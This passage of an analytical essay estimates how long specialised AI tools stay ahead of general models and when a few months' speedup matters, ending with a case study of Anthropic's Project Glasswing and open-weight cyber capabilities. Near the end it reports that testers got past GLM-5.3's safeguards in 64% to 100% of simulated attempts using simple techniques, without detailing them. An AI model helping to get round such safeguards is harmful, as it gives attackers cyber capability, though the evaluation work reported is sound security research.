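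3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the gain, G.

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own. One of their cases was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain, G, was more than 20. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model with 7 times its computation. It gained nothing in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so G was 1 for that task.

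Most of the improvements that could be measured had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, usually on the tasks that suited them best. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Running costs varied much more. An agent called LATS, which explores many possible solutions to a problem, enabled GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4 at programming, with a gain of more than 10, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem. A fair test would let the plain model use as much computation as LATS, for instance by answering many times and choosing the most common answer. It might show that anyone willing to pay for the extra computation could get some of the gain without LATS.

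The method fails when a plain model can't do the task at all. A language model with no connection to laboratory equipment can't synthesise a chemical no matter how long its developers train it, so a system that connects the two has no meaningful G. For such tools, the lead depends on when somebody else builds a similar connection.

These figures come from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and are now out of date. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues already found that asking a model to reason step by step produced smaller gains in more recent models. Newer research has concentrated on the developers' own methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The measured gain also varies widely with the older design chosen for comparison. Scaffolds may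 well have the same problem, in which case a team should measure G on the model it will use.

### From a gain to months

The remaining step is to find how long general models take to make up a factor of G. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. For example, if developers use twice as much computation and each unit does twice as much, effective compute has grown fourfold. Let g be its monthly growth on a logarithmic scale. After t months general models have e^(gt) times the effective compute they started with, and they match the tool when this factor equals G. Hence

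months = ln(G) / g.

If the gain is 5 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then g is ln(10)/12, or 0.192, and the lead lasts ln(5)/g, or 8.4 months. With hundredfold yearly growth, g doubles to 0.384 and the lead falls to 4.2 months.

Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the gain, a team has to raise its gain from 5 to 25 to double its lead from 8.4 months to 16.8. Each month of delay before launch shortens the lead by a full month. If the team measured its gain on January's best model, spent four months finishing the product and launched it with the same model, only 4.4 of the 8.4 months would be left.

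When background growth is faster, a lead lasts fewer months, but general models advance further in each month. Effective compute rises by 21% a month if it grows tenfold a year, and by 47% a month if it grows hundredfold. A lead of 8.4 months at the first rate covers the same fivefold increase as a lead of 4.2 months at the second.

Whether the lead in months or the lead in AI progress matters more depends on what people do with it. A ministry that needs six months to train its staff can use an 8.4-month lead but not a 4.2-month one. Safety researchers might instead want a tool for inspecting AI systems before general models have five times today's effective compute. The tool's lead then covers the same stretch of AI development whichever speed AI advances at, but at the faster speed the researchers have half as long to use the tool. That may be enough time if AI does most of their work and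 speeds up along with everything else, but it may not be if they have to wait for meetings and approvals.

### How fast is effective compute growing?

Nobody can observe this growth directly, so researchers estimate its two parts. According to figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. More recent numbers are roughly in line with this, but they cover serving customers as well as training. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on computation was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Computing capacity itself had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

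Researchers disagree much more about efficiency gains, meaning how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in an earlier estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about threefold from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Eli's best guess in the LessWrong post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is 6.3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives direct estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho thinks the yearly improvement could be tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

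*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest of the single estimates, about 60-fold per year. One commenter on LessWrong thought 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low.

The table multiplies each efficiency figure by 4.1 to account for growth in computation, except for Eli, who uses 4.5. The last column shows the lead from a gain of 5.

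| Efficiency estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 9× | 9.0 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 12× | 7.7 months |
| Eli | 6.3× | 28× | 5.8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10× | 41× | 5.2 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 246× | 3.5 months |

The efficiency estimates differ by a factor of almost 30, but the resulting leads differ by a factor of only 2.6, again because of the logarithm. The 60-fold figure is probably wrong for this purpose. It describes how quickly developers find more efficient ways to reach a level that some model has already reached, which they can often do by training a small model on a larger one's answers. A general model catching up with a leading tool usually has to reach a new level. Without that figure, the estimates imply that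 a gain of 5 currently gives a lead of between five and nine months.

Even this estimate may slightly overstate the tool's lead. Effective compute, as defined here, includes training but not the computation a model uses while answering. Epoch lists growth in computation used while answering among the changes that came with the acceleration of 2024. If general models keep improving through longer reasoning as well as training, they will catch up sooner than the formula predicts.

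### When a lead shrinks gradually

The advantage from an eight-month lead shrinks over those months because general models keep catching up. A simple way to account for this is to give the advantage a half-life. If it halves every six months, the share left after t months is 2^(−t/6). Integrating this share over all future time gives 6/ln(2), or about 8.7 months. The shrinking advantage is worth as much as the full advantage held for about 8.7 months and then lost at once.

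Three quarters of this total, or 6.5 months, comes in the first year, so slow adoption reduces it substantially. If users need three months to start, they miss the period when the tool is furthest ahead, and the total falls from 8.7 to 6.1 months.

The six-month half-life is an illustration, and how the gain actually shrinks depends on how well the makers maintain the tool. If they never update it, the formula for months implies that the gain declines steadily on the logarithmic scale. A gain of 5 then reaches zero after 8.4 months. It averages half its starting size over that time, which is equivalent to 4.2 months of the full advantage. If the makers switch to each new model and the scaffold helps every one equally, the gain doesn't shrink until a rival copies the scaffold. A half-life suits the cases in between, where each new model makes part of the scaffold redundant. Makers can estimate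 the half-life by running each new model with and without their additions.

Adding up shares in this way also assumes that half the gain for two months is as good as the full gain for one month. That may be roughly true of a forecasting tool that many people consult every day, but it is false for a treaty-verification system that both governments will accept only if it catches 95% of violations.

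### When the months are wrong

A test that is too easy or too hard can hide a lead or make its size impossible to measure. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, every leading model scored below 1%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. With an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. The adapter clearly helped, but a system barely good enough for 99.9% and a far better one would get almost the same score. If a plain model reaches 99% next spring, the lead will appear nearly gone on this test, though harder games might show that it isn't. A tool's makers should therefore look for tests on which both the tool and the plain model score in the middle of the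 range.

High scores also don't always carry over to useful work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, some newer and some older. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

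A benchmark can understate or overstate a tool's lead. A general model may match a specialised tool on a benchmark and still be worse in an office, where it has to find the right files and work out what the client wants. The tool's lead in practice then lasts longer than the benchmark suggests. But if the tool's makers tuned it to the same benchmark, its lead in practice was never as large as the benchmark suggested. Trying both systems on a few dozen of the intended users' real tasks would be slower than running a benchmark, but it would show whether the benchmark had understated or overstated the lead.

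Even if a tool's lead is measured perfectly, the speedup can be different. It is smaller if a rival was about to launch a similar tool, and it can be larger if the team's work helps general models catch up sooner. Suppose a team launches a negotiation tool in January, and general models would have matched it in September without the team's work. The team publishes its test cases, large AI companies train on them, and general models catch up in May. The measured lead is four months, but the team's users got the tool eight months earlier than they otherwise would have, and everyone with an ordinary chatbot got the same ability four months earlier.

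## When can a speedup of a few months decide an outcome?

A speedup of a few months usually doesn't decide an outcome, because people can still do in September most of what they could have done with the tool in June. It can be decisive if the tool would otherwise arrive just after the danger it protects against, or if someone uses those months to make a one-off decision that the tool could have improved. A few months can also matter a lot if a harm or an advantage is compounding, or if a mistake made in the meantime is permanent.

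### Arriving before the danger

Forethought's main argument for small speedups is *order reversal*, which means getting a protective tool into use before the danger instead of after it. For example, DNA screening software checks whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen. A commenter on *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would prefer decent screening to come before cheap benchtop DNA printers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. If the printers spread first, someone could print parts of a deadly virus without screening.

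Let D be the number of months by which the screening would come into use after the printers if nobody did extra work on it. A speedup of s months reverses the order only if

0 < D < s.

If D is 2, a speedup of three months brings the screening one month before the printers. If D is 5, the screening still comes two months after them. If D is −4, the screening would have come first without the speedup.

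Nobody knows D in advance, but people can say roughly how likely different values are. Suppose these follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that the speedup reverses the order is then

Φ((s − μ)/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the tool and the danger are equally likely to come first, μ is zero. With a standard deviation of 12 months, a three-month speedup reverses the order with probability Φ(0.25) − Φ(0), or 59.9% − 50%, which is about 10%. If the best estimate puts the tool 24 months behind, the chance is Φ(−1.75) − Φ(−2), or about 1.7%.

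| Best estimate for the tool | 1-month speedup | 3-month speedup | 6-month speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the danger | 1.9% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Same time as the danger | 3.3% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| 12 months after | 2.1% | 6.8% | 15.0% |
| 24 months after | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.4% |

In a close race, each extra month adds about three percentage points, so even a small speedup helps. But people need a reason to think that the race is close. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden thought it unclear whether AI's ability to analyse problems such as the risk of an AI takeover would come before or after the abilities that cause those problems. That suggests a μ near zero, but someone who is that unsure should also use a larger σ. With a σ of 36 months, the 10% chance that a three-month speedup decides the outcome falls to 3.3%.

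The model also assumes that the tool works on arrival and that the people who need it adopt it at once. If the screening has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, a 50% chance of being adopted widely enough, the 10% becomes 2.5%. A delay in adoption has to be included in D. If laboratories need nine months to install the screening but can use the printers immediately, μ rises from 0 to 9 and the chance falls from 10% to about 8%.

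When a three-month speedup reverses the order, the tool arrives only about a month and a half ahead on average, and never more than three months ahead. That is enough if the screening comes built into every printer, but it may be too little if a government first has to notice the screening exists and then pass a law requiring it. The Forum post makes the related point that getting particular technologies in the right order is a more "brittle" protection than delaying the dangerous one, because a delay also leaves time for norms, laws and defences that nobody has thought of yet.

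### When general progress drives both dates

An AI tool and the danger it addresses often depend on the same general models, so their arrival dates tend to move together. If general progress is a year slower than expected, both may come a year later, and the gap between them hardly changes. People can therefore be very unsure when either will arrive and still have a fair idea of the gap.

Suppose each date has a standard deviation of 24 months, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The standard deviation of D is then

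24 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

The standard deviation of the gap between the two dates is about 34 months if the dates are independent and about 11 months if their correlation is 0.9. When the expected gap is zero, a three-month speedup has a 3.5% chance of reversing the order in the first case and an 11% chance in the second.

Shared progress makes a speedup less useful if the tool is far behind. When the tool is expected 24 months after the danger, the same correlation lowers the chance of a reversal from 2.8% to 1.3%, because if the tool arrived earlier than expected, the danger usually would too. With these numbers, correlation raises that chance only if the tool is expected less than about a year and a half after the danger.

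A correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, but some evidence points to a strong shared driver. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and the main factor in the scores rose with the models' release dates. However, these are correlations between the scores of existing models, and when tools and dangers arrive also depends on buyers, regulators and laboratories. The correlation may be close to 1 for two uses of the same coding agent, but it is probably much lower for DNA printers and screening, because better language models won't solve every chemistry problem that holds the printers back.

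In its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of projects to prepare for advanced AI, the think tank IFP argues that people can influence the order in which AI capabilities arrive. AI improves fastest where it has plenty of training data and few obstacles in the physical world, so releasing data for a defensive use could speed up that use relative to an offensive one.

Faster general progress can also shorten the gap between the danger and the tool. Suppose the danger appears when general models reach a certain score on Epoch's capabilities index, and the tool needs models that score 5 points higher. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the tool arrives 4.3 months after the danger, so a three-month speedup isn't enough. At 28 points a year, the gap is 2.1 months, and saving three months by finishing legal checks early would let the tool arrive first. A scaffold that raises performance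 by the equivalent of 3.5 points wouldn't be enough, because it saves three months at the recent rate but only a month and a half at the faster one.

### A decision that comes once

A tool can be useful for years and still arrive too late for the decision where people needed it most. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents.

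Suppose governments keep to this timetable and settle the main terms in the eighth month, leaving only the wording for the last four months. A negotiation tool ready in the ninth month can help only with the wording. If extra work makes it ready in the sixth month, it could help the diplomats agree on who may inspect what, which probably matters more than the wording.

If the diplomats are equally likely to settle the terms in any of the twelve months, a three-month speedup within that year has a 25% chance of getting the tool to them in time. That is higher than the 10% in the close race above because the decision has a narrower range of possible dates. Adoption is also easier because only a few delegations, rather than thousands of laboratories, have to accept the tool. But a delegation may well distrust an AI negotiator that a foreign company built a few months earlier.

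The one-year timeline is also only Guterres's request, and talks often overrun. If these talks slip by three months, the tool will be ready in time without any extra work. If governments review the framework every year, missing the first round means waiting a year for the next, which is bad, but not as bad as missing the only round.

### When harm or progress compounds

A short delay can do a lot of damage if the harm keeps multiplying. England began its first COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave, that locking down a week earlier could have reduced this to 25,600, and that waiting another week would have raised it to 132,800. The ranges are wide (15,900 to 38,400 for the earlier lockdown), and an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless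 the autumn restrictions also came earlier.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a different model and got a similar result. Locking down a week earlier would have prevented 74% of confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 deaths. It could also have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Locking down two weeks earlier would have prevented 93% of cases. Each week of speedup divides the number of cases by nearly four, so the first week prevents 74% of them and the second only another 19%.

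How much a given speedup achieves depends on how fast the harm grows. Acting one week earlier would have roughly halved deaths in England. In Sierra Leone's Ebola outbreak, according to *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak*, the response would have had to start about four weeks earlier to halve the costs and the loss of health. Starting four weeks earlier would have prevented about 8,800 deaths, mostly in districts where cases were growing exponentially.

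These studies measured the effect of acting earlier. A tool that detected an outbreak a week sooner would have this effect only if the government then acted a week sooner. If ministers waited until hospitals were full before closing schools, the tool would not help.

Advantages can also compound, though usually less dramatically. Forethought suggests that even scaffolding that the next model will make obsolete can be worth building if it helps produce training data faster. Suppose a tool arrives three months early, and the data collected in that time saves another month on the second version. If each later saving is a third of the one before, the head start grows from 3 months to 4, then to 4.3, and never passes 4.5. If general models replace the tool after its second version, the head start stops growing at 4 months. Forethought also expects such compounding to be temporary. The effect could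 be larger in AI research, where a better system can help build its successor.

### Choices that nobody can undo

Suppose an AI company plans to release an open-weight model in June, but a tool that could show whether the model helps people make pathogens won't be ready until August. If extra work brings the tool forward to May, the company can test the model before release and keep it private if it does help. If the tool comes in August, thousands of people may already have copies that the company can't recall. If the company instead offered the model only through its own website, it could withdraw the model in August, after two months of public access.

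The company could also wait until August. When one organisation controls the date of an irreversible decision, postponing the decision has the same effect as speeding up the tool and may cost much less. Waiting is less effective if a competitor will release a similar model in July anyway.

Beliefs can also become hard to change. Finnveden worries in Forethought's series that people will let AI assistants choose what information they see, and that some will ask for protection from arguments for views they now find reprehensible. If one of those views is correct, they may never find out. To help them, a good fact-checking tool would have to reach them before they asked for that protection.

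### Can early advice shape what people believe later?

Finnveden thinks the way societies form beliefs may be *path-dependent*, meaning that early choices keep affecting it long after better tools become available. If so, a tool that is briefly ahead could have lasting effects. He gives several reasons, some in the January 2024 series and others in an essay that August.

One such case is a feedback loop in people's judgement. People often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear enough, but people with poor judgement may be unable to tell which methods lead to it, so they keep their bad methods and their judgement stays poor. This seems plausible for ethics or the long-run effects of AI, where nobody can check the answer soon. It is less convincing for short-term forecasts, because anyone can see from a tournament table which forecaster did best, even without knowing how to forecast.

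Yet good scores haven't made human forecasting popular. Finnveden admits that it has never "taken off", and guesses that professions change their habits slowly and that forecasting skill alone wasn't enough to beat experienced professionals. In his August essay for Forethought, he expects AI forecasting to catch on more easily, because people already measure AI numerically and AI will eventually be useful enough to create strong incentives to adopt it. This is reasonable, but it weakens the argument for a speedup. If strong incentives will make people adopt AI forecasters anyway, a head start of a few months probably won't determine whether they do.

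Finnveden's second argument is that people can agree on a method more easily before they know what conclusions it will produce. Two political parties might accept an AI adviser while each still expects its advice to favor their side. Once its advice on taxes has gone against one party, that party has a reason to call it biased. He therefore suggests setting up a non-partisan government agency for AI advice early, much as the US Congress created its Budget Office in the 1970s.

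General chatbots already answer controversial questions every day, so some of the opportunity to agree on an AI judge before seeing its answers has gone. But new disputes keep creating more of it. Two governments could agree now on how an AI system will judge suspected treaty violations in 2028, before either has accused the other. They may be able to do this before the tool is finished, using only a description of how they will build and test it. The losing side can still walk away after the first unwelcome verdict, so it would help if leaving had serious consequences.

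A third reason to start early is that trust takes time to build. Finnveden suggests that the first organisation in a field may gain a semi-permanent advantage from its longer track record. Faster AI does little to shorten this wait. For example, a forecaster can't show in less than a year that its live predictions about events a year ahead are accurate.

A good record can also go out of date, as it did for the bot that kept running GPT-4o. A two-year record may therefore be better evidence about the organisation than about the model it now uses. That may be enough for a ministry deciding whom to trust, just as people trust an audit firm whose staff change.

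In his August essay, Finnveden also wrote that he could imagine AI companies either continuing to work on forecasting and strategy or using AI almost entirely for technical research. He acknowledged that this might just reflect his own ignorance. Since then, Google DeepMind and xAI have entered forecasting systems on ForecastBench, so AI companies have shown at least some interest in forecasting without a philanthropic push.

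The need for a track record is the strongest of these arguments, because building one takes calendar time that later progress can't replace. But it is mainly a reason to start publishing forecasts now, even with a mediocre tool. Having a tool that is three months more advanced would add much less to the record than starting the record a year earlier.

### Dangers without a date and defences that arrive slowly

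Most dangers have no single arrival date. Criminals have used AI for some time, for example, and their attacks may get steadily worse. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a continuing contest in which attackers try to get past several layers of defence before the defenders detect them. In this model, the chance of at least one breach depends strongly on how fast the defenders detect attacks relative to how fast the attackers advance.

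As a simplified example, suppose that defenders work twice as fast as attackers at each of five layers, so an attack gets past each layer one time in three and through all five about once in 243 attempts. If a better tool makes the defenders three times as fast as the attackers, an attack gets past each layer one time in four and through all five about once in 1,024 attempts. Getting that tool three months early then prevents about three quarters of the breaches that would have happened in those months, although the benefit is spread over the whole period rather than coming at one decisive moment.

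A gradual danger also doesn't have to lower the expected benefit of a speedup. If the danger comes in ten equal steps, and a three-month speedup has a 10% chance of preventing the harm from each, the speedup prevents one step's harm on average. That is the same expected benefit as a 10% chance of preventing all ten at once, but the speedup is much less likely to prevent all the harm when the danger is gradual.

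A more damaging objection is that adoption is slow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that critical infrastructure can run unpatched software for years or even decades, because operators can't stop the system, the developer has gone out of business or other equipment needs the old version. Suppose owners install a protective update at a steady pace over three years. If attacks begin during that time, a three-month speedup means that an additional 8% or so of all the systems are protected. The speedup helps those owners, but it may not save a network that attackers can enter through any one unprotected machine.

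Biological defenses face similar delays. IFP credits the US government's Operation Warp Speed with producing a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than usual. But IFP expects vaccines and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps to reach people more slowly than the worst pandemics would spread, so it also wants controls on who can order dangerous DNA.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that defensive technology is unlikely to be enough on its own because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there are five such dangers, and each has an independent 60% chance of being stopped by a defence in time, the chance of stopping all five is 7.8%. A speedup that raises one of those chances to 70% raises the chance of stopping all five to only 9.1%. The paper acknowledges that defences may still prevent some dangers. Preventing one pandemic is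 worth a lot even if other dangers remain.

Sometimes the same capability provides both the attack and the defence. A model that can find flaws in software helps people repair a program or break into it. Speeding up that capability can't put the defence first, because it brings the attack forward by the same amount. The order depends on who gets access first and who can act faster. One opportunity for defenders is the *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a leading developer first has a capability and when it becomes widely available.

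*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that faster general progress can help defenders. In its model, large organisations have the newest technology, and small ones, including potential attackers, get it T years later. If technology improves by a fraction g each year, attackers have 1/(1 + g)^T of the frontier level of technology. With a one-year lag, that is 50% if technology doubles yearly and 25% if it quadruples. If AI also immediately gives small groups half of what they lack, these figures become 75% and 62.5%, so defenders gain less from faster progress.

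A technical lead may not protect anyone if attacking is much easier than defending. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. Defenders might then need a lead of years, so a few extra months with the better model would change little.

### A short test for any tool

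1. Name the danger or decision and estimate when it will come. If there isn't one, a three-month speedup mostly gives people three more months of the tool's ordinary benefits.
2. Estimate when the people who matter would be using the tool without the extra work. If that is two years or more after the danger, a few months are unlikely to change the order.
3. Consider what would happen if the tool came three months late. The speedup matters most if the harm would double in that time or if nobody could repair it afterwards.
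4. Count the people who have to adopt the tool. One ministry may manage it in a few months, but a defence that requires every hospital to replace its old computers may be years late either way.
5. Check whether the same work would help attackers just as much, and whether someone could delay the danger or the decision more cheaply.

Screening for DNA printers does well on the first and third questions, but its makers would have to get it into nearly every printer sold. A forecasting tool for one ministry needs few users, so the value of speeding it up depends mainly on whether that ministry has an important decision to make before general models catch up.

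## What did early access to AI gain for software defenders?

Early access gave some software defenders nearly five months with a powerful tool for finding flaws before attackers could download a comparable one. Large companies used the time to repair many flaws in their own products, but volunteers who maintain free software received reports faster than they could deal with them. Repairs also protect people only once they install them. Nobody can yet say how many attacks the head start prevented.

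On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. (Anyone can read and reuse the code of open-source software, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

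The model soon found flaws that people had missed for years. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

### Attack and defence share the skill

Finding a flaw means reading code and noticing a case its programmer didn't foresee, such as a file too large for the space set aside for it. Attackers need this skill as much as defenders do, so Anthropic could only influence who used it first and how quickly defenders acted.

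Glasswing's effect depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If Anthropic would have released the model to everyone in April, the partners got it no earlier than they would have anyway, and thousands of hospitals and small companies got it later or not at all. The gain in that case was that attackers also had to wait. If Anthropic would have kept the model to itself until it had better safeguards, the partners gained months of use, and attackers were no worse off.

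### Repair is slower than discovery

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious.

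Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. The table shows these numbers alongside later ones from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which cover flaws of every severity.

| Open-source flaws | Rated serious, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
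|---|---|---|
| Reported by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 75 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers. It reported 3,225 of them without first having an outside firm confirm them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

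The numbers fall at each stage because people do most of the work after discovery. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Suppose discovery takes 30 days and the later steps take another 30. A model that finds the flaw in one day cuts the total from 60 days to 31, but even instant discovery can't bring it below 30.

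Just checking the remaining 31,590 findings would take Anthropic's checkers almost four years at their average rate of about 700 a month. That average runs from February, when Anthropic began looking for open-source flaws with an early version of the model, to November. Fewer than 31,590 need checking, since many are minor or duplicates, but the models were also still finding more flaws.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws across 281 projects in May. By November there were more than three times as many, across 680 projects.

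A long list of flaws can still help people who can repair only a few of them, because they can choose the worst, but this requires reliable severity ratings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports an evaluation in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In May the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, spent hours on five flaws that the model had marked as confirmed and was left with one, of low severity.

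Companies fixing their own code have moved much faster, since they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report first. Anthropic's customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a product built on a model that was already generally available.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and much better techniques for steering them, running many at once and filtering the results. A company that had received the model in April without these techniques would probably have gained less.

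The harshest public count comes from VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger added nearly 12,000 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15, to 217. Cornelißen compared this with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 leaves out many repairs. The dashboard lists 629 repairs, including flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. Neither number covers what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired privately in their own products, which may be the larger part of what Glasswing achieved.

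Even with 629 repairs, maintainers had dealt with only 12% of the reports. That share should rise because many reports were recent, but the head start will have ended by then.

### How long was the head start?

The length of the adaptation buffer depends on which later model counts as widely available. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similarly large jump in cyber skills the same month as Mythos Preview, but OpenAI could still watch for misuse and ban users. The more important date for attackers is when they can download a comparable model and run it without supervision.

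The first candidate was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported in mid-August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that selected security partners evaluated the model during that time. So Z.ai also gave its own defenders a head start, although two weeks is enough for only the fastest of them.

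Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a closed competitor, but other testers also found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at the time.

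If GLM-5.3 is the right comparison, the whole buffer lasted between six and seven months, from Anthropic's first use of the model in February to the end of August. The launch partners had access for just under five months of that. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. These had access for less than three months of the buffer. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, and most of those had no head start.

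Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months of that June announcement. The first open-weight one came out less than three months after it. A defender who had planned around the forecast would have been only partway through the work by then.

### Two ways to measure the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in July by looking for the older closed model that each new open-weight model resembled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. The second was a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The attack on the best known network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

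GLM-5.2, the June predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

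AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such tests and because a model may stall on one by losing track of a long plan rather than from a lack of hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Epoch used a cyber version of its capabilities index to find when the best closed model was at GLM-5.3's level. The lag is longer than the four months Epoch found in May for AI in general. Open-weight developers may have put more effort into other skills, or the closed models may have pulled further ahead in cyber.

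The cyber estimates from AISI and Epoch overlap but differ, partly because they cover different open-weight models and tests. AISI also reports a range across two kinds of task, while Epoch combines its results. Epoch's comparison also came after the closed models' big jump in April. After such a jump, an open-weight model released in August that beats February's best closed model but not April's is still about six months behind. AISI had cautioned that its July result couldn't show how soon open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

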